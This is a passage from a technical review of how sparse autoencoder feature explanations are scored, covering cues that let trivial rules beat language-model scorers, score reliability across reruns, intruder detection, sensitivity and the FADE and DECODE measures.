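Position         1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 . . . . . . . 17
Activating       - - - - - - - - X X - - - - - - -
Activating       - - - - - - - - X - - - - - - - -
Non-activating   - - X - - X - - - - - X - - X - -
Non-activating   - - X - - X - - - - - X - - X - -
```

The number of marks also helps distinguish activating texts from negatives. In each negative, the pipeline marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. In the activating texts, it leaves weakly active tokens unmarked, so negatives have 3.6 marks on average and activating texts have 1.9. A rule that classifies a text as activating whenever its number of marks differs from the fixed number for negatives reached 0.969.

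Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the current code, without knowing for certain which version had produced the runs. The middle-token rule depends on where the negatives' marks fell, though the count rule doesn't. If each negative had its own random positions, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the middle one about 21 per cent of the time. Chen calculates that the middle-token rule would then score 0.880. That is still above the language models' average, but the rule would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

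### The same kind of cue elsewhere

Other pipelines have different versions of the problem. Chen built fuzzing texts with delphi's current code and found that by default it no longer centres the activating texts. But it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a negative, while only 4.3 per cent of activating texts have a mark there. A rule that accepts any text whose 25th token is unmarked therefore accepts 95.7 per cent of the activating texts and rejects every negative, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

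| Test texts | Best rule based on one position | Rule based on number of marks | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default setting | 0.978 | 0.944 | not run |
| Delphi, centred texts | 0.994 | 0.935 | not run |

The Gemma results cover only 27 runs on 12 features. The strongest token can be anywhere in the 127-token texts used in those runs, so the middle position reveals almost nothing, but the number of marks still differs, with about 20 in the negatives and about nine in the activating texts. For the centred delphi texts, Chen chose the best position after seeing the data. SAEBench also centres its texts, but it uses them for detection without marks, so these rules can't be applied to them.

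Delphi's random seed also causes the overlap mentioned earlier, in which the explainer has already seen ten of the fifty test examples. Chen doesn't measure the effect, but we can estimate it. Suppose all fifty are activating texts, and the scorer accepts all ten that the explainer has seen instead of its usual 70 per cent. Sensitivity would rise by 0.06 and balanced accuracy by 0.03, as much as many of the differences between pipeline versions in EleutherAI's comparisons.

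In OpenAI's simulation data, the files for each neuron list the five strongest texts first. Chen applied a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every other token. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue. The comparison shows that knowing which five texts are strongest is enough to reach an average correlation of 0.16 on such data.

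### Did the scorers use the cue?

A rule can exploit the marks, but the language models may not have done so. If they had followed the middle-token rule consistently, they would have scored much higher than 0.838. Chen tested three language models on 50 features and looked at the texts for which the rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven activating texts had no mark on the middle token, and the models accepted nine, nine and ten of them. All three models rejected all five negatives that had a mark there. Sixteen texts per model is weak evidence, but nothing in these results suggests that the models relied on the middle token.

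It is less clear whether the language models used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features for which the count rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The models may have used the unusual number of marks in the negatives, or features that activate sharply on one or two tokens may be easier for both the models and the rule.

EleutherAI's score of 0.51 with random explanations also suggests that scorers do poorly using the marks alone, although that experiment may have used different code from the versions Chen examined. Chen reports that in the equivalent test for detection, Jev, the commercial model from the section on agreement with simulation, scored 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones. Rerunning Neuronpedia's fuzzing texts with shuffled explanations would directly test how much its scorers depend on the marks.

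For many uses, ranking features in the wrong order matters more than scoring them too high. Chen tested for this in a preregistered analysis. Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred texts and on ordinary passages without the cue. Under the criterion set in advance, Chen would have concluded that the cue distorted the ranking if the scores on centred texts agreed better with a rule that always predicts the middle token than with the scores on ordinary passages.

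The rank correlation with the ordinary passages was 0.73, higher than the 0.51 for the middle-token rule. The test therefore did not show that centring ranks features wrongly, though the scores were partly related to centring. The test could have missed a moderate distortion, because when Chen mixed artificial rankings, it detected a distortion only once the cue made up 60 per cent of the mixture. It also covered only one scorer doing simulation, so it provides little evidence about the order of Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores.

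Jev averaged 0.478 on the centred texts and 0.331 on ordinary passages, where 44 of the 49 features scored lower. Some of that drop may be because the ordinary passages were longer and included more random text.

A scorer trained on such texts is at greater risk, because it could mostly learn where the cropping puts the strongest token. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's centred texts to predict which tokens activate a feature. On features it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the true activations. A version trained without explanations reached 0.438, or 83 per cent of that. On ordinary passages, the correlation for the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

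### Removing the cues

Chen proposes a different fix for each cue. The pipeline can remove the position cue by cutting passages so that the strongest token is equally likely to be at any position. Chen built such a set for 49 features, with 64-token passages from ordinary web text. On this set, always predicting the middle token gave a correlation of 0.003, and always predicting the best single position for all features gave only 0.015. An earlier attempt joined four centred texts into one passage, but it failed because it created four predictable positions.

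Building these passages required recomputing the activations. The recomputed values had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when the special token that marks the beginning of a text was included, but only 0.08 when it was left out. GPT-2 gives the first position a vector about 29 times as long as the others, and if an ordinary word is there, the SAE assigns most of a feature's activation to that word.

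For fuzzing, the marks in negatives need to follow the same pattern as the marks in activating texts. Chen proves a limit for any rule that reads only the marks:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV}).$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible gap between how often activating texts and negatives satisfy some condition on their marks. For delphi's 25th token the gap is 0.957, which accounts for the score of 0.978. If the pipeline copied each negative's marks from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length, TV would be zero and no rule that uses only the marks could beat chance on average. Chen derived this fix but did not build or score any texts with it, so we don't know how much the scores on Neuronpedia would change.

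The third cue remains whenever a simulation test mixes strong and random texts. Chen recommends reporting the correlation within texts separately, which shows how much of a score could have come from the cue, although it doesn't remove it. Scores should also appear next to the best result a rule can get without the explanation.

On the passages without a position cue, scorers still did much better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones. When Chen shuffled the explanations, Jev's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. However, a rule that used the true activations to pick the best position for each feature did nearly as well as Llama with the right explanations, scoring 0.171.

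## Whether the scores repeat when the test is rerun

Controls like these test validity, which is whether a score measures what it should. Reliability is whether the score comes out the same when someone reruns the test. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, Chen's rule of accepting every text with a marked middle token would give nearly the same result each time, even though it ignores the explanation. But if an explanation scores 0.85 on one set of texts and 0.60 on the next, neither score is much use for judging it.

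### The intraclass correlation

If researchers run a test several times on the same features, each feature gets several scores. The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variance between features with the variance between runs for the same feature:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if every feature gets the same score on every rerun, and 0 if the scores show no consistent differences between features. Researchers usually call an ICC of 0.75 or more good and one below 0.5 poor.

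A low ICC can come about in two quite different ways, as these invented standard deviations show:

| Case | Spread between features | Noise between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features differ, little noise | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Features differ, much noise | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Features are alike, little noise | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The noise is the same in the top and bottom rows, so a single score is equally repeatable in both. But when features' scores are close, even a little noise is enough to change their order.

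### An experiment with four kinds of change

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by a team at ETH Zürich, measured whether the scores repeat for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. The main SAEs had 16,384 and 65,536 features, with about 160 active per token. The team aimed for 250 features in each experiment. Google's Gemini Flash wrote the explanations and did all the scoring.

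Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the team used a score called purity. The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the explanation, and purity is high if the feature's strongest activations fall on the texts that express it clearly. The team then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus, which was the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code;
- the draw, meaning which ten texts came from a pool of the feature's 100 strongest, with a new explanation for each of five draws;
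- the explainer, Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation tested on the same texts as the original.

These are the ICCs, with Pythia before the slash and Apertus after it:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
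| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Rewording an explanation hardly affects its simulation or detection score, but it affects its fuzzing score a lot. Drawing a new sample makes all four scores unreliable, including detection, which the team considers the most stable overall.

Detection's low values across draws look like the bottom row of the invented example. On Pythia, the detection scores in a draw had a standard deviation of about 0.056. With an ICC of 0.178, that implies standard deviations of roughly 0.024 for lasting differences between features and 0.05 for noise. The test used ten activating and ten random texts, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. Detection scores therefore repeated to within about one text in twenty, but the lasting differences between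 features were even smaller. Random guessing on 20 texts would have produced a standard deviation of 0.11, twice what the team observed, so something in the set-up seems to have reduced the spread of scores.

### Simulation scores that rise and fall together

The simulation results have a different problem, which shows up in the average score for each draw:

| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
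|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

The average simulation scores differ by more than 0.6 between draws, and they rise and fall together in two unrelated models. The average purity scores do so just as closely. If luck had affected each feature separately, it would have mostly cancelled out in an average over 239 Pythia features, leaving an error of about 0.02. So each draw must have something in common for all features. A shared random seed could explain this, for instance if draw 2 took the same ten places from every feature's ranked list. In that case, the experiment compared five particular selections of places, and its simulation and purity results partly reflect those selections.

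The features' scores also changed relative to one another, so the shared shift is only part of the problem. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the simulation ICC on Pythia only from −0.02 to about 0.12.

One Pythia feature got almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in every draw. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The simulation score must therefore have varied mainly because the test texts changed. With the simulation prompt printed in the paper, the model is told to give one number per text, whereas OpenAI's method predicts one per token. These results may therefore not apply to ordinary simulation scores.

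### Steady averages and changing rankings

Average detection scores were much steadier. Across the five draws, they stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus. If the noise is independent across features, noise of 0.05 per feature shrinks to about 0.003 in an average over 239 features. Rankings don't benefit from this averaging, because each position depends on a single feature's score.

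To measure how much the top of the ranking changes, the team compared the sets $A$ and $B$ of the $k$ highest-scoring features in two runs. The Jaccard index is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J_k = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two random sets from a pool of $N$ features would have an index of about $k/(2N-k)$. The team divides the observed index by this value to get the lift, so a lift of 1 is what chance would give.

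For detection on Pythia, two paraphrases shared about nine of their top ten features, while two draws shared fewer than one on average. The lift for the top ten was 42.87 across paraphrases and 2.09 across draws. On Apertus, the lift across draws was 0.99.

With a different explainer, detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.747, close to good, but the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. The ICC depends on the whole range of scores, while the top ten depends on differences among the highest scores, which are often small. When scores can change only in steps of 0.05, many features also tie exactly, and which of them make the top ten may be arbitrary.

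Whether the scores repeat matters most to people who use them to choose features for steering a model or studying by hand. The ICC gives a rough idea of how a chosen feature will score when retested. With an ICC of 0.178, a feature that scored 0.10 above average would be expected to score only about 0.02 above average the next time. It is sensible to retest shortlisted features on new texts before using them.

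Averages over many features, such as SAEBench's, are safer for comparing SAEs. But averaging doesn't remove a shift that affects every feature in a run, as happened in the simulation experiment. Researchers comparing two SAEs should therefore use the same procedure for both and repeat the comparison over several draws.

### Pipeline choices and SAE designs

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* mainly claims that pipeline choices affect scores more than SAE design does. The team compared three designs: a standard one with a sparsity penalty; BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens; and Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of features. They then estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the design and from each of the four pipeline changes.

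On Pythia, the design accounted for at most 2 per cent of the variance in any score. The choice of corpus accounted for 60 per cent of the variance in detection, and the draw for 50 per cent in simulation. The design's largest share was 15 per cent, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46 per cent. (The paper's main text gives 11 and 50 per cent for these two figures.)

These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because features in one SAE have no counterparts in another. If changing the corpus raises one feature's score and lowers another's, both changes add to the corpus's share, but changing the design adds to the design's share only if the average score changes. For detection on Pythia, the averages ranged over 0.033 across corpora and 0.021 across designs, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1 rather than 60 to 1.

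On Apertus, the SAE design seems to matter more than the paper suggests. BatchTopK averaged 0.700 on detection, compared with 0.619 for Matryoshka and 0.618 for the standard SAE. The paper describes all the differences on Apertus as small, but the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka would be about 0.7 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size.

However, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.617 in the explainer experiment, which also used the Pile and Gemini Flash. Its average changed by 0.08 between two experiments in the same paper, as much as the apparent difference between designs. So its apparent advantage may come from which features the team included, or from some other difference between the experiments. This change supports the team's practical warning better than the percentages do.

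### When a change of corpus is informative

A low ICC across corpora can reflect real differences between the corpora rather than a fault in the score. A feature that responds to legal phrases may be easy to explain from court records and hard to explain from source code. The team acknowledges this, but argues that it can't account for the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which it treats as two collections of general web text. The Pile also contains academic papers and dialogue, though, so differences in the text may still explain some of that disagreement.

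One Pythia feature got explanations about bacteria and disease from three of the corpora and about computer viruses from the code corpus. Its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, and the team suggests that the feature represents a broader idea of infection. An Apertus feature got explanations about titles and headings from the Pile, passive constructions from Wikipedia and assembly language from the code, with nothing obvious in common. Its explainer may have described whatever each corpus contained.

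The team tried to use the similarity of explanations as a low-compute warning sign of unstable scores. They embedded the explanations and found that the average cosine similarity stayed high, from 0.82 across corpora on Apertus to 0.95 across paraphrases. They concluded that similar explanations don't guarantee similar scores, as the algebra feature clearly shows. But the explanations about headings, passive constructions and assembly language still had an average similarity of 0.81, so a value of 0.82 is no evidence that two explanations agree.

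The corpora were also small, at 320,000 tokens each (10,000 sequences of 32 tokens), compared with the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used. Of the 258 Pythia features active somewhere in the Pile sample, only 143 had ten activating texts. Many explanations and scores were therefore based on fewer examples than intended.

### Is fuzzing unreliable?

The team concludes that fuzzing "should not be used as a stand-alone reliability measure". The strongest evidence is the ICC across paraphrases, 0.240 on Pythia and 0.267 on Apertus, because the texts stayed the same and only the wording changed. Gemini Flash, which was also the scorer, wrote the paraphrases. When GPT-4o mini wrote them for Pythia instead, the ICC was 0.328, with a confidence interval from −0.164 to 0.679.

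But average scores on the fuzzing test in these experiments were close to chance, between 0.51 and 0.57, compared with a median of 0.76 in EleutherAI's paper. If a scorer can barely tell right marks from wrong ones, its scores will reflect few real differences between features, and the ICC will be low however the explanations are worded.

The set-up also differed from delphi's in ways that could explain the low scores. The explainer saw only the ten most strongly activating texts instead of 40 from the whole range of activation. The wrong marks were in activating texts, as in the harder July 2024 version of fuzzing rather than delphi's current default. The printed prompts lack the solved examples that EleutherAI gives its scorer.

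How well the scores repeat probably depends heavily on the number of test texts. In EleutherAI's main comparisons, the middle half of the fuzzing scores lay between 0.67 and 0.86, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14. At an accuracy of 0.76, randomly choosing 200 test texts adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If nothing else varied between runs, the ICC would be about 0.95. With 20 texts, the noise would rise to about 0.10 and the ICC would fall to about 0.67.

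These are upper limits, because a new draw also changes the explanation and the scorer may answer differently when rerun. Still, they make it unlikely that delphi's fuzzing scores are as unreliable as those in the Zürich experiments. Repeating delphi's default test several times on the same features would show whether they are. Either way, the advice not to rely on fuzzing alone is sound, and Paulo and colleagues also give it.

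### Changing the scorer

Gemini Flash scored every explanation in the Zürich study, so its results leave out one more source of variation. Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same explanations, with these medians:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

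Replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the scorer makes little difference to fuzzing and detection scores, but replacing it with Llama 8B lowers both. The 8B figures may be a copying error. If they are correct, a weaker scorer can lower the median fuzzing score by 0.06, twice the gap between the larger and smaller Gemma SAEs.

Two scorers can have equal medians and still disagree about individual features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this agreement more directly in *C2R*. They proposed a training penalty that discourages an SAE from splitting one concept across several features, and used a detection-style test to check that the features remained interpretable. For each of 128 features per SAE, GPT-5-mini judged 15 texts that the explainer hadn't seen. The team then repeated the scoring with GPT-5. Within each SAE design, the two models' scores had a Pearson correlation between 0.81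 and 0.94.

This is much better agreement than the Zürich team found across draws. However, both judges come from OpenAI and may make similar mistakes. A Pearson correlation also doesn't show whether one judge is stricter than the other, so scores from papers with different judges may not be comparable.

Jin and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini with human raters. They gave the same answer 97.3 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. Agreement can be that much higher than the correlation if one answer is much more common than the other. If the correlation is for the same yes-or-no answers, and GPT-5-mini and the raters said yes equally often, only about 5 or 6 per cent of the answers were yes. A judge that always said no would then have agreed with the raters about 94 per cent of the time. The correlation is therefore more informative, and it indicates good but imperfect agreement.

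### A stability check and a reporting checklist

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends checking stability before treating a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs. Researchers run the whole evaluation several times, varying one part of the procedure, preferably the draw. They then calculate the ICC and the lift for the top-ranked features. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 is a warning that the results may not repeat.

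The threshold for the lift is very low. With a pool of about 240 features, two top-ten lists with a lift of 2 share fewer than one feature on average, so a ranking can pass and still be useless for choosing features. Reporting how many features the lists share would be more helpful. The ICC threshold should also be reported with the spread of scores, since a low ICC can mean either that the test is noisy or that the features have similar scores.

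Checking whether the scores repeat is affordable. At the 2024 Llama price, five runs of fuzzing and detection on 500 features would cost about $65, plus a little for new explanations.

The team's reporting checklist has five entries:

- the corpus, with its size and the kinds of text in it;
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them;
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one;
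- the explainer's name and version;
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the lift.

The checklist has no entry for the scorer or for the choice of non-activating texts. Both can change a score substantially, so a paper could meet every item on it and still omit information readers need to compare its scores with other papers' scores.

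## Telling a bad feature from a bad explanation

A researcher may not know what to fix even when a low score repeats on every rerun. The feature may respond to texts with nothing in common, so that no short explanation could fit it. The explainer may have missed a pattern. Or the explanation may be right, but the scorer may be too weak to apply it. The researcher will want to retrain the SAE if the feature seems to be at fault, or use a better explainer if the problem seems to be the explanation. Separating these causes requires a test that removes one of them, or holds one fixed while another changes.

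### Finding the odd text out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the explanation. In their test, intruder detection, a judge sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the judge has to find the fifth, the intruder, which does not. The four activating texts come from the same decile of activation strength, and the intruder comes from texts that activate other features. Brackets mark the active tokens in the four texts and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder. For the "stop" feature, a round might look like this (the sentences are invented):

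```
1:  whatever happens, don't<< stop>> taking the tablets
2:  the children won't<< stop>> asking about the dog
3:  the council approved the<< budget>> on Tuesday
4:  please don't<< stop>> on my account
5:  it won't<< stop>> raining before the weekend
```

Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features and averaged 65 per cent. If they guessed whenever they didn't see the pattern, they saw it in about 56 per cent of rounds. Accuracy was above 80 per cent for a third of the features and below 30 per cent for one in seven.

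Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its accuracy on each feature had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. With 56 features, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.91. No score correlated as strongly with human ratings in EleutherAI's original study, but the raters there had a different task from the scorers.

The human results come from two people who had designed the test and knew SAEs well. They saw each feature in 10 to 20 rounds on average, so they could learn to recognise it, though they shuffled the features to limit this. Claude had no memory of earlier rounds. The two people mostly did better than Claude, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the model isn't using patterns humans can't see. Familiarity with the features may explain part of the difference.

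The subject model was also very small. The features came from four layers of SmolLM2, which has 135 million parameters. Features in larger models may depend on more abstract patterns, which four short texts might not reveal.

Even without an explanation, the score still depends on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, so with that judge almost every feature would have looked incoherent.

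The result also depends on the choice of intruder. In the round above, a judge can pick the third text just by noticing the word "stop", without seeing that the feature requires "don't" or "won't" before it. The test shows that the activating texts have something in common, but not exactly what the feature responds to. Single-token features from an SAE trained on a random transformer would probably also pass.

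### Strong and weak activations

People found the intruder 78 per cent of the time when the activating texts came from the strongest deciles. Model judges were up to 20 per cent more accurate on the strongest decile than on the weakest, but even on the weakest they did well above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75 per cent even for weak activations, so weak activations aren't always noise.

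In another version, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. When four texts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 per cent of the time. If a feature marked only the presence of one concept, texts from different deciles should look alike, and the judge should do no better than chance. For many features, then, the texts that activate them weakly look different from those that activate them strongly, and a single short explanation may not cover both.

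In the reverse task, where the intruder was a strongly activating text among weakly activating ones, Llama was right only about 13 per cent of the time, which is below chance. Perhaps the strong text looked like the clearest example of whatever the others had in common, so Llama picked one of the vaguer texts instead.

### Replacing the judge with an embedding model

Intruder detection needs a capable language model. Paulo and Belrose also tried example embedding scoring, which replaces it with an embedding model of just 22 million parameters. The method takes an activating text as a query and measures whether it lies closer to other activating texts than to non-activating ones. If $\mathbf{q}^+$ is the query's vector, and $\mathbf{e}_i^+$ and $\mathbf{e}_i^-$ are the vectors of $N$ activating and $N$ non-activating texts, the difference is

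$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\cos(\mathbf{q}^+,\mathbf{e}_i^+) - \cos(\mathbf{q}^+,\mathbf{e}_i^-)\big).$$

A non-activating query gives a second difference, with the two groups exchanged. The score is an AUROC computed from these differences over many queries.

This is very fast, but its correlation with human intruder accuracy was only 0.48. Like embedding scoring, it is poorly suited to features that respond to a single word, and the embedding model is unlikely to encode what the brackets mean.

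On the same 56 features, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human intruder accuracy, and detection scores had a correlation of 0.50. Fuzzing, which relies on an explanation, matched human results better than a test that needs no explanation but has a weak judge. The sample is too small to be sure of this ranking, but the result suggests that removing the explanation helps only if the judge is good.

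Features that get different results on the two tests are the most useful for diagnosis. If people can find the intruder but the fuzzing score is low, the problem is probably the explanation or the scorer. If both scores are low, the problem is more likely to be the feature. However, the intruder judge sees only four activating texts, compared with 40 for delphi's explainer, and may miss a pattern that takes more examples to notice.

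### Clear but hard to put into words

Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and use that understanding to tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. They reject the assumption that the meaning must fit into a short explanation. Their view is plausible, since people can recognise a writer's style without being able to define it.

Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that a judge can do the task without being given an explanation. A judge who sees "stop" marked in four texts has more or less formed an explanation already. To show that some features are clear but can't be put into words, the researchers would need to find features with high intruder accuracy that even careful explanations fail to capture, and they don't identify any. Such features could be one reason the correlation with fuzzing is imperfect, but bad explanations,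 scorer errors and noise would lower it too.

Even if such features exist, they would be less useful than ones with good explanations. A researcher can search a million explanations for "medical advice", but would have to look at examples of a feature that had no explanation.

### Features that miss texts they should respond to

The texts that activate a feature can look coherent even when the feature fails to activate on many similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on a text similar to its activating examples. In a detection test, sensitivity is instead the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts.

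EleutherAI had already asked a model to write texts that fit an explanation, then checked whether those texts activated the feature. When the texts didn't activate it, either the explanation or the feature could be bad. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples instead of an explanation. The model writes ten similar texts, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of them that activate it.

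In early trials they also included an automatic explanation in the prompt, which made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After looking at samples, they thought the explanations were sometimes too general and imprecise. The prompt already contained examples, so a good explanation should not have had this effect. This is fairly direct evidence that the explanations were a problem.

The main experiment used an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested were highly sensitive. But of the 1,347 with a SAEBench-style interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on five or fewer of the ten new texts, and 23 on two or fewer. Ten texts is a small sample, but if every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.85, only about 13 would activate on five or fewer by chance, and almost none on two or fewer.

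About 6 per cent of the high-scoring features in this study had poor sensitivity. The post *automating interpretability with agents 2* overstates this result, citing the study as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features.

The new texts may have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues ran a blinded check on features with high interpretability scores. The annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, rated 79 per cent of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate the feature.

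This shows that the texts looked right to people, but the feature may depend on a pattern that people didn't notice. Suppose a feature responds to "don't stop" only in medical advice, and 13 of its 15 examples are medical. GPT-4.1-mini might write texts about buses and rain, and a person might find them just as good. The feature would get a low sensitivity score because it was narrower than it looked, even though it was coherent. In other cases the exceptions may be arbitrary, as in feature absorption.

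Wider SAEs had less sensitive features on average. Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven SAE designs tested. SAEBench's interpretability scores tend to rise with width, so a researcher who looked only at those would miss the drop in sensitivity.

The averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues included a feature only if it had 15 activating texts in a sample of 2 million tokens and at least 90 per cent of those texts still activated it after being cropped to about 21 tokens. This excluded 51 per cent of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79 per cent in the largest ones. Features that are rarer or depend on longer passages could be better or worse than those included.

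### Four measures instead of one

If one score can't separate the causes, several scores together might. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measure four properties of a feature and its explanation:

- *Clarity* is high if texts that a language model writes from the explanation activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do.
- *Responsiveness* is high if ordinary texts that express the explanation activate the feature more strongly than texts that don't.
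- *Purity* is high if the feature's strongest activations occur only on texts that express the explanation.
- *Faithfulness* is high if changing the feature makes the model write more about what the explanation describes.

For clarity and responsiveness, the score is $|2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1|$, which is 0 if activations don't separate the two groups of texts and 1 if they separate them completely. Purity is the average precision,

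$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall from accepting every text whose activation is above the $j$-th threshold.

One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because strongly activating texts mention a belt. Clarity is low because a model given only "belt" writes about clothing. This pattern suggests that the explanation is close but imprecise. Another feature has low purity even though its explanation describes the main concept correctly, because the feature also responds to other things.

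A feature can be explainable even when an explanation of it has low purity. If a feature responds to both bacteria and computer viruses, "bacteria" will have low purity, but "bacteria and computer viruses" might score well on all four measures. Puri and colleagues accept an explanation that lists unrelated concepts, as long as it covers everything the feature responds to.

They used GPT-4o mini to compare explanations of features from two Gemma 2 2B SAEs. Some came from Neuronpedia, and others from a pipeline whose prompts the team had refined with the help of FADE:

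| Explanations | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADE team | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| FADE team | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Clarity is the lowest of the three measures in every row, and many features, like the one for "under someone's belt", had low clarity but moderate or high responsiveness and purity. Within each SAE, the team's explanations scored 0.14 to 0.17 higher on clarity than Neuronpedia's. The SAE is the same in each comparison, so that part of the shortfall in clarity must come from the explanations. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the team had tuned its prompts with these measures.

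The larger SAE scores lower on all three measures. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features divide concepts more finely, which makes a precise explanation harder to write. The sensitivity results suggest another possible cause, since a feature that doesn't activate on suitable texts will have low clarity even with a perfect explanation.

But insensitive features probably aren't the main cause. A feature that activated on 93 per cent of well-written texts and on no ordinary ones would have a clarity of about 0.93, roughly twice the 0.46 in the table. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different layers and Tian and colleagues excluded about half of the features at this width. Insensitivity could explain the whole gap only if the excluded features hardly ever activated on suitable texts.

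Better explainers improved clarity somewhat. On the smaller SAE, clarity was 0.50 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.54 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Showing the explainer 50 activating texts instead of five raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60. Most of the shortfall remained, and it could be due to the features or to weaknesses that all these explainers share.

### Experts who mostly blamed the features

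*DECODE*, a visual tool for diagnosing failed explanations, gave a very different breakdown of the causes of failure. Three researchers with interpretability experience used it on an SAE with 16,384 features in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, it showed activating examples, explanations by three language models, and each explanation's fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

The experts sorted the features into five categories. A feature could be well explained. It could have explanations that missed a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix ("missed syntax"), or in the topic or tone ("missed context"). It could activate on texts with no coherent pattern ("noisy activation"). Or it could be one of two features that divided a concept arbitrarily ("incoherent splitting"). Each expert labelled fewer than 110 features by hand with one of these categories, and a classifier trained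 on the labels sorted the rest:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

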